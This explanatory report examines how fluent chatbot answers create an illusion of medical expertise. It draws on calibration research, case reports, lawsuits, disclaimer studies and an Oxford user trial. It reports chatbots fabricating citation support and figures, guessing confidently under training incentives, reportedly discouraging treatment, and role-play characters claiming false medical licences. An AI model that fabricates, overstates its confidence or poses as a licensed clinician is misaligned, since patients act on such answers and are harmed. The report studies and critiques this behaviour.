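# How language models create an illusion of expertise in healthcare and cybersecurity

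## How fluent answers suggest expertise, and how confidence is checked

A language model is a program trained first to continue passages of text, using large amounts of it, and then to answer questions. People ask medical and computer security questions of chatbots such as ChatGPT, which are built on these models. The replies usually sound like a professional wrote them. An answer about chest pain reads like a doctor's note, and an answer about a flaw in a web server reads like a security analyst's bulletin. The content is often as expert as it sounds, because the best current models are highly competent in both fields, but weaker answers are written in the same style.

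An illusion of expertise occurs when the way an answer is written leads a reader to think the model is competent on that question when it isn't. The definition applies to single answers, so a model that gets 19 questions out of 20 right can still produce the illusion on the twentieth. The illusion comes mainly from fluency, meaning how smooth, well organised and professional an answer reads, regardless of its content. It is dangerous in medicine and security because most people asking can't check the answer themselves, and acting on a wrong one can mean a missed emergency or a server left open to attack.

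### From manner to competence

How expert a person sounds is a fairly good guide to their competence. Someone who writes a convincing referral letter has usually spent years among patients, because the vocabulary and the sense of what to emphasise come with the training and are hard to pick up without it. Suppose nine in ten specialists can write a convincing specialist's note, and one in ten laypeople can. A convincing note then multiplies the odds that its writer is a specialist by nine. With a language model, the useful comparison is between its right answers and its wrong ones. If 99 in 100 of each read professionally, the multiplier is 1, so the professional style gives the reader no evidence about whether an answer is right. A model that is right 95% of the time on some kind of question still deserves a good deal of trust on the next question of that kind, but its prose doesn't help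 the reader identify the 5% of answers that are wrong.

Two studies of hiring found that written applications became less informative once workers could use AI to write them. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines the proposals that freelancers send to employers on an online platform. Before language models, tailoring a proposal closely to the job took effort, and employers paid more for workers who did it. After the mass adoption of language models, that premium fell sharply, and how well a proposal was tailored no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines a similar platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. Unlike a patient reading a single answer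 on a screen, those employers had many letters to compare and records of past jobs to check.

Fluency also influences readers in a way that doesn't depend on any such reasoning. Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information "processing fluency", and people tend to judge easier statements truer. *Processing of veracity cues* recounts an experiment in which Reber and Schwarz showed participants true and false factual statements in either black or yellow ink on white. Participants judged the yellow statements true at about the rate of chance, and the black ones true more often than that, whether or not they were. Repetition and clear speech have similar effects. The usual explanation, which *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* sets out, is that people have learned that ease goes along with truth, a reasonable habit that misleads them in some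 settings. Applying these findings to clinical prose is an extrapolation, though, because the experiments varied how easily people could see or hear a sentence, not how professional it sounded.

People without expertise in a topic are worse at assessing the expertise of others, according to Bower, Han and colleagues (2024) in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*. Steyvers and Peters (2025) cite this finding in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* and infer that non-experts may be especially open to influence from surface features, such as the length of an answer or the absence of expressed doubt. Experiments on readers can test this inference.

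In *Between Knowledge and Care*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) collected 784 questions that 21 people with type 2 diabetes in China reported having asked chatbots. Physicians and researchers chose 66 of them, and seven physicians scored the answers of four models, including GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-R1, out of 120 points. Answers to factual questions averaged about 99 points, and answers to questions asking for guidance on medication averaged about 88. In interviews, the physicians described polished answers that did not make important warnings clear. One covered the side effects of metformin, a common diabetes drug, but played down that patients must stop taking it before a scan with contrast dye. Another gave the pros and cons of a ketogenic diet without stating clearly that people with kidney disease should avoid it.

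Chen and colleagues call this pattern a "fluency illusion", in which well-structured, confident language creates an impression of authority that the content may not warrant. They propose that people notice the quality of the language, infer authority from it, and then act on the answer uncritically. The idea comes from interviews, and their evidence covers only the start of this process. They did not measure whether patients believed the flawed answers, and the patients never rated the answers that the physicians scored. The patients also insisted that they would follow their doctor whenever doctor and chatbot disagreed, but this protects them only on questions they take to a doctor.

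### Why models answer confidently

Much of the text a model learns from was written by people who knew their subject. Textbooks, clinical guidelines and security advisories mostly state things flatly, so a model trained to continue such text tends to do the same. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi imagines a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned in great detail how a diagnosis sounds.

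Weisenthal (2025), in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat*, puts a similar contrast into mathematics. Let π be a policy, a rule that leads from a patient's characteristics X to a treatment T, and let U be the benefit to the patient. The patient needs the policy with the highest expected benefit:

π* = arg max E[U(T, X)]

Imitation solves another problem. It looks for the policy closest to π₀, which is whatever clinicians already do, with KL standing for a common measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

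π̂ = arg min KL(π, π₀)

That second formula doesn't include the benefit U. If the clinicians in some community prescribed statins based on cholesterol levels alone, a perfect imitator would do the same, regardless of the effect on patients' hearts. Imitating clinicians who follow good evidence can still produce good advice, but sounding like a clinician is a separate goal from choosing well for the patient, so achieving it doesn't prove that a model's advice is good.

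Nor does a model learn every kind of content equally well from text. Here Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, supply the central argument (three of the four were at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT). Imagine a sorting task: a program sees statements, half of them valid and half of them random plausible errors, and has to label each one. Any language model can do this after a fashion, by labelling a statement valid when it assigns that statement a probability above a fixed threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write errors:

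error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors. It is small when there are many ways to be wrong, as with a birthday, which has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The term δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the text. The first stage of training, which trains the model only on prediction, tends to keep δ small.

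Language models rarely make spelling or grammar mistakes because both follow patterns that recur throughout the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, and the theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A professional register is surely a pattern like spelling, while a side effect mentioned in a single paper or the catalogue number of an obscure software flaw is much more like a birthday. On this account, models can sound expert while getting such facts wrong because the register is easier to learn.

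A chatbot's answer can sound certain even when the underlying model is uncertain. A model without the relevant fact may properly spread its probability over many possible answers, but the chatbot then samples one and writes it as a plain statement. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, each gave a different title with a university and a year, and all the titles and years were wrong.

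Developers next train the model on human preferences. Raters compare answers, a second program called a reward model learns to predict which ones they would choose, and developers adjust the language model until its answers score well. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. This may have slightly affected GPT-4. The probabilities it assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched its accuracy before further training, but less closely afterwards. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests reward models' bias toward confident responses as a possible cause, though comparing one model before and after training can't isolate the cause. Similar training has also reduced some errors, including common misconceptions.

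The tests used to compare models also reward guessing. Most of these benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than declining to answer whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. If a wrong answer instead loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing scores better on average only when the probability of being right is above t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and a guess with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points on average.

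Developers choose between models and methods by their benchmark scores. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Nature, 2026), the same team showed how this can discourage a method that reduces errors. They put 4,326 short factual questions to four leading models of late 2025, then added a simple check in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers disagree. The check reduced GPT-5's errors but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Under a scoring rule that subtracted a point for each error, the check raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. The team also tried telling the models in advance that declining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which sets the same incentive as a penalty of three or nine points for each error. Without the check, all four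 models scored worse at both levels than they would have by declining every question.

### Three places where an answer can fail

A model can avoid confident errors by declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the 2025 paper, compares two models on a set of short factual questions. They got similar shares right, 24% for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini declined only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. When o4-mini gave an answer, it was right about 24% of the time, compared with about 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

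What a model knows is therefore different from how well its answers indicate their own reliability. "Knows" here means only that the model reliably gives the right answer to a clear question. A model lacks this knowledge when the fact was too rare in its training text or the problem is too hard. Better training or a search tool may fix this.

A model's reported confidence fails when it is a poor guide to which answers are right, even though the model does well overall. More knowledge reduces the number of wrong answers but doesn't show readers which ones are wrong. The remaining errors may even become harder to spot, because a reader who has seen fifty good answers in a row has less reason to check the next.

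An exchange can fail even when the model would answer correctly given a full account of the case. The patient may leave out the symptom that matters, or the right explanation may sit unmarked in a long list. One physician whom Chen and colleagues interviewed complained that, for a patient with constant fatigue, the model listed everything from poor glucose control to thyroid disorders without indicating which to pursue. A confidence score on the underlying medical question would not solve that problem.

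### Measuring confidence against accuracy

Researchers can measure a model's confidence in two main ways. Stated confidence is the certainty that a model expresses in its answer, as a number ("90% sure") or in words ("almost certainly"). Token probability is the probability that the model assigns to the pieces of text it writes, called tokens. On a multiple-choice question, this is the probability of the letter A, B, C or D. For an open answer, the probability of one exact wording is a poor measure of the probability that the content is true, so researchers sometimes ask the model whether its own answer is true and record the probability it assigns to "true".

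Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual comparison is with a weather forecaster, who is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. For N answers, let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i, between 0 and 1, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Overconfidence is average confidence minus average accuracy, when the result is positive:

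overconfidence = (1/N) Σ cᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Too much confidence on some answers can cancel too little on others in that sum. Expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids the problem by sorting the answers into groups with similar confidence and averaging the size of the gap in each group, with nₘ as the number of answers in group m:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Zero is perfect. The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

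Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A hypothetical model answers 60 questions at 95% confidence and gets 48 right, and answers another 40 at 70% confidence and gets 28 right. Accuracy in the 95% group is 80%, a gap of 0.15. Accuracy in the 70% group is 70%, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by the group's share of answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. Average confidence is 85% and average accuracy is 76%, so overconfidence is also 0.09. The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Each right answer at 95% adds 0.05² and each wrong one adds 0.95². At 70%, the amounts are 0.3² and 0.7². The total is 19.35, and dividing by 100 gives a Brier score of about 0.19.

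None of these figures directly answers the question a patient or a security analyst has, namely which answers to distrust. That is a matter of discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

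AUC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The model in the example scores only 0.57 because its 24 wrong answers are split evenly between the two confidence levels.

Suppose a model with the same 76% accuracy attaches "76% sure" to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model instead stated 95% on every right answer and 85% on every wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, yet a user who had learned the pattern could catch every error.

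| Confidence the model states | Accuracy | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or 70%, as in the example | 76% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 76% on every answer | 76% | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 95% if right, 85% if wrong | 76% | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.00 |

The Brier scores are nearly identical, which is a good reason not to rely on them alone. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that poor calibration leads a user to misread the confidence score, whereas a score with zero discrimination contains no useful information. Discrimination also depends on how good the model is at the task, so a difference in AUC between a strong model and a weak one may not reflect a difference in self-assessment. AUC depends only on how answers are ranked by confidence, as *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition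 in Large Language Models* (2025) notes, so a model can raise or lower all its confidence scores together without changing it.

Language models' confidence can separate their correct answers from their incorrect ones better than chance. Steyvers and Peters report an AUC of 0.78 for GPT-3.5, now a very old model, on a set of multiple-choice questions. This result is hard to reconcile with the stronger claim in Quattrociocchi's essay, that a model cannot tell a reliable claim from an unreliable one except by analogy to earlier language. Whatever the mechanism, the signal exists, but it is imperfect and much of it may never reach the reader.

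A chatbot's user normally sees only the wording of an answer, not the token probabilities behind it. In the studies that Steyvers and Peters review, token probabilities consistently discriminate better than stated confidence, meaning that they better separate right answers from wrong ones. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated, or closer to actual accuracy, in the three models where they could compare the two. Both results can hold because discrimination and calibration are different properties. Michael and colleagues also point out a flaw in their comparison. The models reasoned in writing before they answered, and once the reasoning has named option C, the probability of writing "C" next is high whether or not C is correct.

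Across six sets of questions and 11 models, Michael and colleagues found average stated confidence of 88% against accuracy of 79%, but the gap varied widely. In one test, a model guesses the age at which a person will die, given the person's sex and an age the person has already reached. It also states the chance that the guess falls within a certain number of years, which is compared with the true chance from US life tables. The models' average stated chance was 34% for a margin of one year, when the true chance was about 10%, and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, when the true chance was 92%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but much less than accuracy did. Psychologists have long known this pattern in people as the hard-easy effect.

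Models that reason at length before answering did much better on this test, with an average ECE of 0.04 against 0.15 for the others, and models have improved considerably since. The pattern is still a concern for medicine and security, because a model can look well calibrated, or even underconfident, on average across a mostly easy test while being far too confident on the hard questions, where readers most need a warning.

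## Patients who followed chatbot advice, and the warnings that disappeared

### A substitute for table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He had no psychiatric history when he went to an emergency department and said that his neighbour was poisoning him. His doctors traced the poison to the sodium bromide in his diet.

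The first clue was the anion gap in his blood tests, which doctors calculate by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium. It is normally a small positive number, but his was 141 − (126 + 36) = −21. The chloride reading was falsely high because the hospital's test also reacts to bromide, which is chemically similar. A bromide test later measured 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range.

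Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and increasingly paranoid. After he tried to escape, the doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. They gave him intravenous fluids, which help the body flush out bromide, and the antipsychotic risperidone. As his mind cleared, he mentioned recent acne, fatigue, insomnia, unsteadiness and great thirst, which all fit bromide poisoning. He spent three weeks in hospital, came off risperidone before he left, and was still stable two weeks after discharge.

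He told the doctors that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that the literature only discussed cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride instead. He had read in his exchange with ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, and he bought some online. Eichenberger and colleagues think ChatGPT's answer probably concerned other uses, such as cleaning.

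They never saw the conversation, so they don't know what he asked or whether the reply contained a warning. They infer from the dates that he used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, its suggestions included bromide. The reply included a remark that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Their test shows that one old model could produce such an answer, but not whether the man received the same one or how newer models would respond.

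If he did receive something similar, the model's knowledge was not really the problem, because bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses. The exchange failed because nothing in it established that he meant to eat the substitute. It is less clear that an illusion of expertise misled him. He already had a theory and some training in nutrition, and a bare list of chemicals might have persuaded him as much as a polished paragraph.

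### A research report on leukaemia

How the answer was presented probably mattered more to Joe Riley, who trusted a report that cited medical research. Riley was a 75-year-old retired neuroscientist in Seattle with chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, a cancer of the white blood cells that often progresses slowly. His son Ben told the story in an essay, *The role of AI in the death of my father*, and Teddy Rosenbluth reported it for The New York Times in an article that The Star reprinted as *He warned about the dangers of AI* (2026).

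In August 2024 Riley's oncologist, Eddie Marzbani, told him it was time to start treatment. Riley asked for time to think and came back convinced that he had Richter's transformation, a rare complication in which this leukaemia turns into a far more aggressive cancer, and that the recommended drugs would make it worse. Marzbani found no evidence of the complication in Riley's symptoms, blood tests or scans. Riley had been asking several AI tools about his cancer. His favourite was Perplexity, a search engine that writes answers with citations, and he sent Marzbani a report he had made with it.

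Ben Riley writes a newsletter about the limits of AI, and his father, Joe, was one of its first subscribers. Ben found out what was happening in the summer of 2025, when he read his father's medical records online. He warned Joe that the report could be full of hallucinations, or things the model had made up, and Joe replied by sending him one of the papers it cited. Ben then emailed two researchers the report cited. One, David Bond, found that it backed its claims with studies only loosely related to them. Some percentages looked invented, and he could not recognise the summary of his own research. Both researchers urged Joe to listen to his oncologist.

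Riley's health was already failing when he agreed to treatment, about a year after Marzbani had recommended it. The drugs lowered his white cell count, but he was frail and asked for a break after a few infusions. He died in December 2025, with leukaemia among the official causes.

In this case the content was wrong, and the citations made the errors harder to see. Riley followed much of the usual advice. He knew not to trust AI on its own, and he often read the cited papers to check that they matched what the tools had written. But he had no medical training, and it took a specialist to see how badly the report matched its sources. The diabetes patients Chen and colleagues interviewed said they would side with their doctor, but Riley held out against his doctor for about a year.

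It is unclear how much the report affected Joe Riley's decision to refuse treatment or how long he lived. Ben Riley attributes his father's belief that he had Richter's transformation to Perplexity, but doesn't think AI killed him. He considers it possible, "perhaps even likely", that without AI his father would have found other research to justify refusing. Joe Riley was afraid of hospitals, and decades of unexplained illness had made him sceptical of medicine. No one can know how long he would have lived if he had started treatment on time.

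### What single cases can't count

Both cases show how chatbot advice can lead to harm, but neither shows how often it does. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that 40 million users a day ask ChatGPT about health, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). If one in a million of them came to serious harm, there would be 40 cases a day, and at one in ten thousand there would be 4,000. A handful of published stories is compatible with either rate, because most cases would never reach a journal or a newspaper. Researchers at Binghamton University, quoted in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026), point out that no record of such harm exists outside the platform and that users have no channel for reporting it.

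Nobody counts the patients who benefit, either. In 2023 the American news site Today.com reported on a boy who had seen 17 doctors over three years for chronic pain. His mother typed the notes from his MRI scan into ChatGPT, which suggested tethered cord syndrome, a condition in which tissue holds the spinal cord in place and stretches it. A neurosurgeon confirmed the diagnosis and operated. This story and Joe Riley's were both remarkable, which gave reporters a reason to cover them. Comparing such cases can't show whether chatbots do patients more good than harm. That would take studies that follow everyone who asks a chatbot for advice, including people with unremarkable outcomes.

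### Fewer disclaimers

Clearer warnings from chatbots might prevent some of the harm. In May 2026 the parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose, sued OpenAI. CNA reports that they allege ChatGPT at first refused to advise him on drug use and warned him of the risks. After OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, they say, ChatGPT began to discuss doses in authoritative language that mimicked a doctor's. OpenAI responded that he had used an earlier version that is no longer available. These are one side's claims, but there is better evidence that one kind of warning became rarer over those years.

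Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, assembled 500 medical questions from common internet searches, 100 each on symptoms, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. Between February and April 2025, they asked 17 models released from 2022 onwards each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer included a statement that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so a recommendation to see a doctor did not count.

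| Year of the models' release | Models | Answers with a disclaimer | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% | 26.3% (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% | 16.5% (GPT-4) |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% | 57.2% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% | 2.1% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) |

The fall is large, but the starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It attached disclaimers to 81% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety, so its warnings about medicines were already rare. The rates also differed greatly between companies, as the 2024 row shows. Because the team tested all the models in early 2025, the table compares older models with newer ones rather than following one product over time. The team used the models through their APIs, so the figures would not include any standing notice that an app shows beside its answers.

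Sharma and colleagues also tested models on 1,500 medical images and report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. Their figures for individual models don't fit the 1.05%. Gemini 2.0 Flash attached a disclaimer to 69% of chest X-rays and to more than a quarter of the mammograms and skin images. A simple average across the four 2025 models is about 10%, which is still a fall of nearly half from 2023.

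Advice to see a doctor was far more common. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) gave four models 227 real questions that patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. The models were tested in July 2025. Of the 908 answers, 97% recommended seeing a medical professional, at least if the symptoms persisted or got worse, and the advice was more urgent for more urgent cases. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the other study, told the patient outright to see a professional in 89% of its answers here. The two studies used different kinds of questions, and people with unexplained symptoms are more likely to need a doctor than people looking up a drug interaction. Still, the contrast suggests that models largely dropped the disclaimer that they were not doctors but kept advising people to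 see one.

A referral does little for someone like Joe Riley, who already had an oncologist and disagreed with him. A disclaimer that appears on every answer can't help a reader pick out the wrong ones, and neither could a constant "76% sure". In the image tests, disclaimers were more common on images that showed possible cancer or pneumonia, so they tracked how serious the disease was rather than how likely the model was to have misread the image.

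More accurate models tended to include fewer disclaimers in their answers about images (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues still want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to the severity of the case, because even a very accurate model cannot replace a professional. Reis and colleagues consider a generic disclaimer or referral the minimum standard, though they describe the evidence on whether disclaimers change behaviour as inconclusive.

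### Laws against posing as a clinician

Lawmakers have mostly targeted claims to hold a licence, a cruder signal than fluency. California has long made it a crime for unlicensed people to call themselves doctors or nurses, but the old rules explicitly covered only individuals and corporations, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025) explains. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, closes that gap. It makes the existing bans on misleading titles enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses such titles in its advertising or operation. It also forbids any "term, letter, or phrase" which implies that a licensed human is providing the advice. Each use is a separate violation.

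The boards that license each profession enforce AB 489 and can ask a court for an injunction. The California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory* also lists cease-and-desist letters, citations and formal discipline. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2025) records the board's support for the bill, but also its staff's belief that the conduct was already illegal where it concerns the practice of medicine, so how much the law adds is open to question. There appears to have been no public enforcement action under the law in its first eleven months.

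It is less clear whether the law covers an answer that merely sounds like a doctor's. While the bill was pending, the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The AI Doctor Is Out* suggested that professional terminology and even conversational tone might be covered. The California Board of Psychology also counts "clinical terminology" that could lead a consumer to believe the system is a licensed provider. But the statute mentions only terms, letters and phrases, and it would be odd to read it as a ban on using medical words to discuss medicine.

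The law prohibits a chatbot from introducing itself as Dr Smith, even if its advice is perfect, but does not require its answers to be right. A chatbot that presents itself as software can therefore recommend a dangerous dose without breaking this law. Joe Riley knew he was reading the output of an AI tool, so a rule against impersonating a human doctor would not have helped him.

On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI platform lets users create and talk to fictional characters, under its Medical Practice Act, which is not specific to AI. According to National Law Review's *‘Emilie’ Is Not a Psychiatrist* (2026), a state investigator told a character called Emilie, whom the site presented as a doctor of psychiatry, that he felt sad and empty. The character offered to book an assessment, claimed a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number.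 Users had interacted with it about 45,500 times by mid-April, as TechTarget's *Pennsylvania vs. Character.AI* reports from the lawsuit. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026) describes a reporter's test of ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots, in which characters on five sites gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers. A sceptical patient can look up a licence number but has no similar way to check expertise implied by a professional tone.

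Other states have written narrower rules. Oregon has barred AI systems from using nursing titles since January 2026. Starting in July 2027, Nebraska and Idaho will require operators to disclose that a chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person might mistake it for a human.

A few lawsuits challenge the impression that chatbots are competent, or the advice itself. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in June 2026. According to Mondaq's *Character Flaw*, the complaint alleges that the company promoted ChatGPT in a way that made people think it could diagnose medical conditions.

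Several private plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence. According to CBS News, David Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT reassured him when he decided not to take a mood stabiliser his doctor had prescribed, though he acknowledges that at other times it urged him to follow his doctor's orders. Scott Winters, a former pastor, alleges that it discouraged him from seeking treatment before a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. OpenAI says its chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that in October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule for reducing her medication that they say ChatGPT designed. These are still allegations. If a court accepted the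 unlicensed-practice argument, a chatbot's maker could be liable for its advice even when the chatbot never claimed to be a doctor.

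## The Oxford trial: members of the public using chatbots for medical decisions

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK invented medical problems and randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot or whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbot users were worse at naming what might be wrong and no better at deciding what to do. The same models did much better when the researchers gave them the problems directly.

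### Ten scenarios and four groups

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the right course of action for each. The conditions ranged from a common cold to gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Each scenario described the patient's symptoms, daily life and medical history, and included irrelevant details, so participants had to work out which ones mattered. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have, and their combined lists became the answer key.

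Participants imagined they were the patient and chose which healthcare service they needed from five options, ranging from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice, and an answer counted as right if it included at least one condition in the answer key.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three models or to a control group, and collected 600 answers from each group, at most two per person. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to websites they trusted, most often the National Health Service (NHS) website. The researchers also tested each model alone by giving it the full text of the scenarios.

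| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition comes up in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names a relevant condition afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

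On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and picked the right course of action in 56.3%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did. The control and chatbot groups did not differ statistically significantly in choosing the right course of action. About 43% of these answers were right, compared with 20% expected from blind guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

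Bean and colleagues conclude on their research group's website that people are "better off" with online searches or their own judgement. The trial's results support this conclusion for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to seek care.

Part of the gap between the models and their users may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included one right condition, so a model that listed many possibilities had more chances to be right than a person who named one or two. Only one answer was allowed for the course of action, and the gap there was much smaller and, for Llama 3, not statistically significant.

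When tested alone, the models also chose the wrong course of action in nearly half of cases, so the poor judgement of urgency came partly from the models themselves. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, offers a likely reason in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). Models are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports, and much less on the open-ended decision-making that doctors learn through experience.

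### How users lost the right answer

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of those users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario described severe stomach pains that lasted an hour but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion.

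The models also made mistakes. In two answers, the model focused on a single term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia", that had little to do with the problem. In two other conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In one conversation, the model recommended calling both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

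A relevant condition came up in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users left it out of their final answer in roughly half of those cases. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were relevant. Random picks from the models' suggestions would have been relevant about 34% of the time, so users' own judgement added very little. Although the differences between the models were small, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often and its users named the fewest relevant conditions.

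A third of the suggestions were right, and users had little besides the wording of the answers to tell them which. When asked to explain their choices, two participants seemed to treat the model as a person, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". This remark is an example of the illusion of expertise, although we can't tell from two remarks how many people reasoned the same way.

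Other participants were more careful. One held back a symptom and later used it to check the model's suggestions. Another noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, corrected it and reached the right conclusion.

After the task, GPT-4o's users were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend a chatbot to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they had done no better at choosing a course of action and worse at naming conditions. Users of the other two models were no more likely than the control group to say they would recommend one.

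### Two messages about the same headache

The Star's article gives the exchanges of two participants who consulted GPT-4o about the same scenario, the subarachnoid haemorrhage. One described a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and light that hurt their eyes. The reply suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and painkillers. The other reported the same stiff neck and trouble with light, but wrote that the headache was the "worst headache ever" and had come on suddenly. That reply recommended going to an emergency room or calling the emergency services.

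The difference between the messages was small but medically relevant, because a sudden, severe headache is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. But the first message already contained enough to justify urgent care. A bad headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, which the second reply mentioned. A doctor who heard the first account would also have asked how the headache began. As Andrew Bean says in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026), doctors are trained to ask about symptoms that patients may not know to mention.

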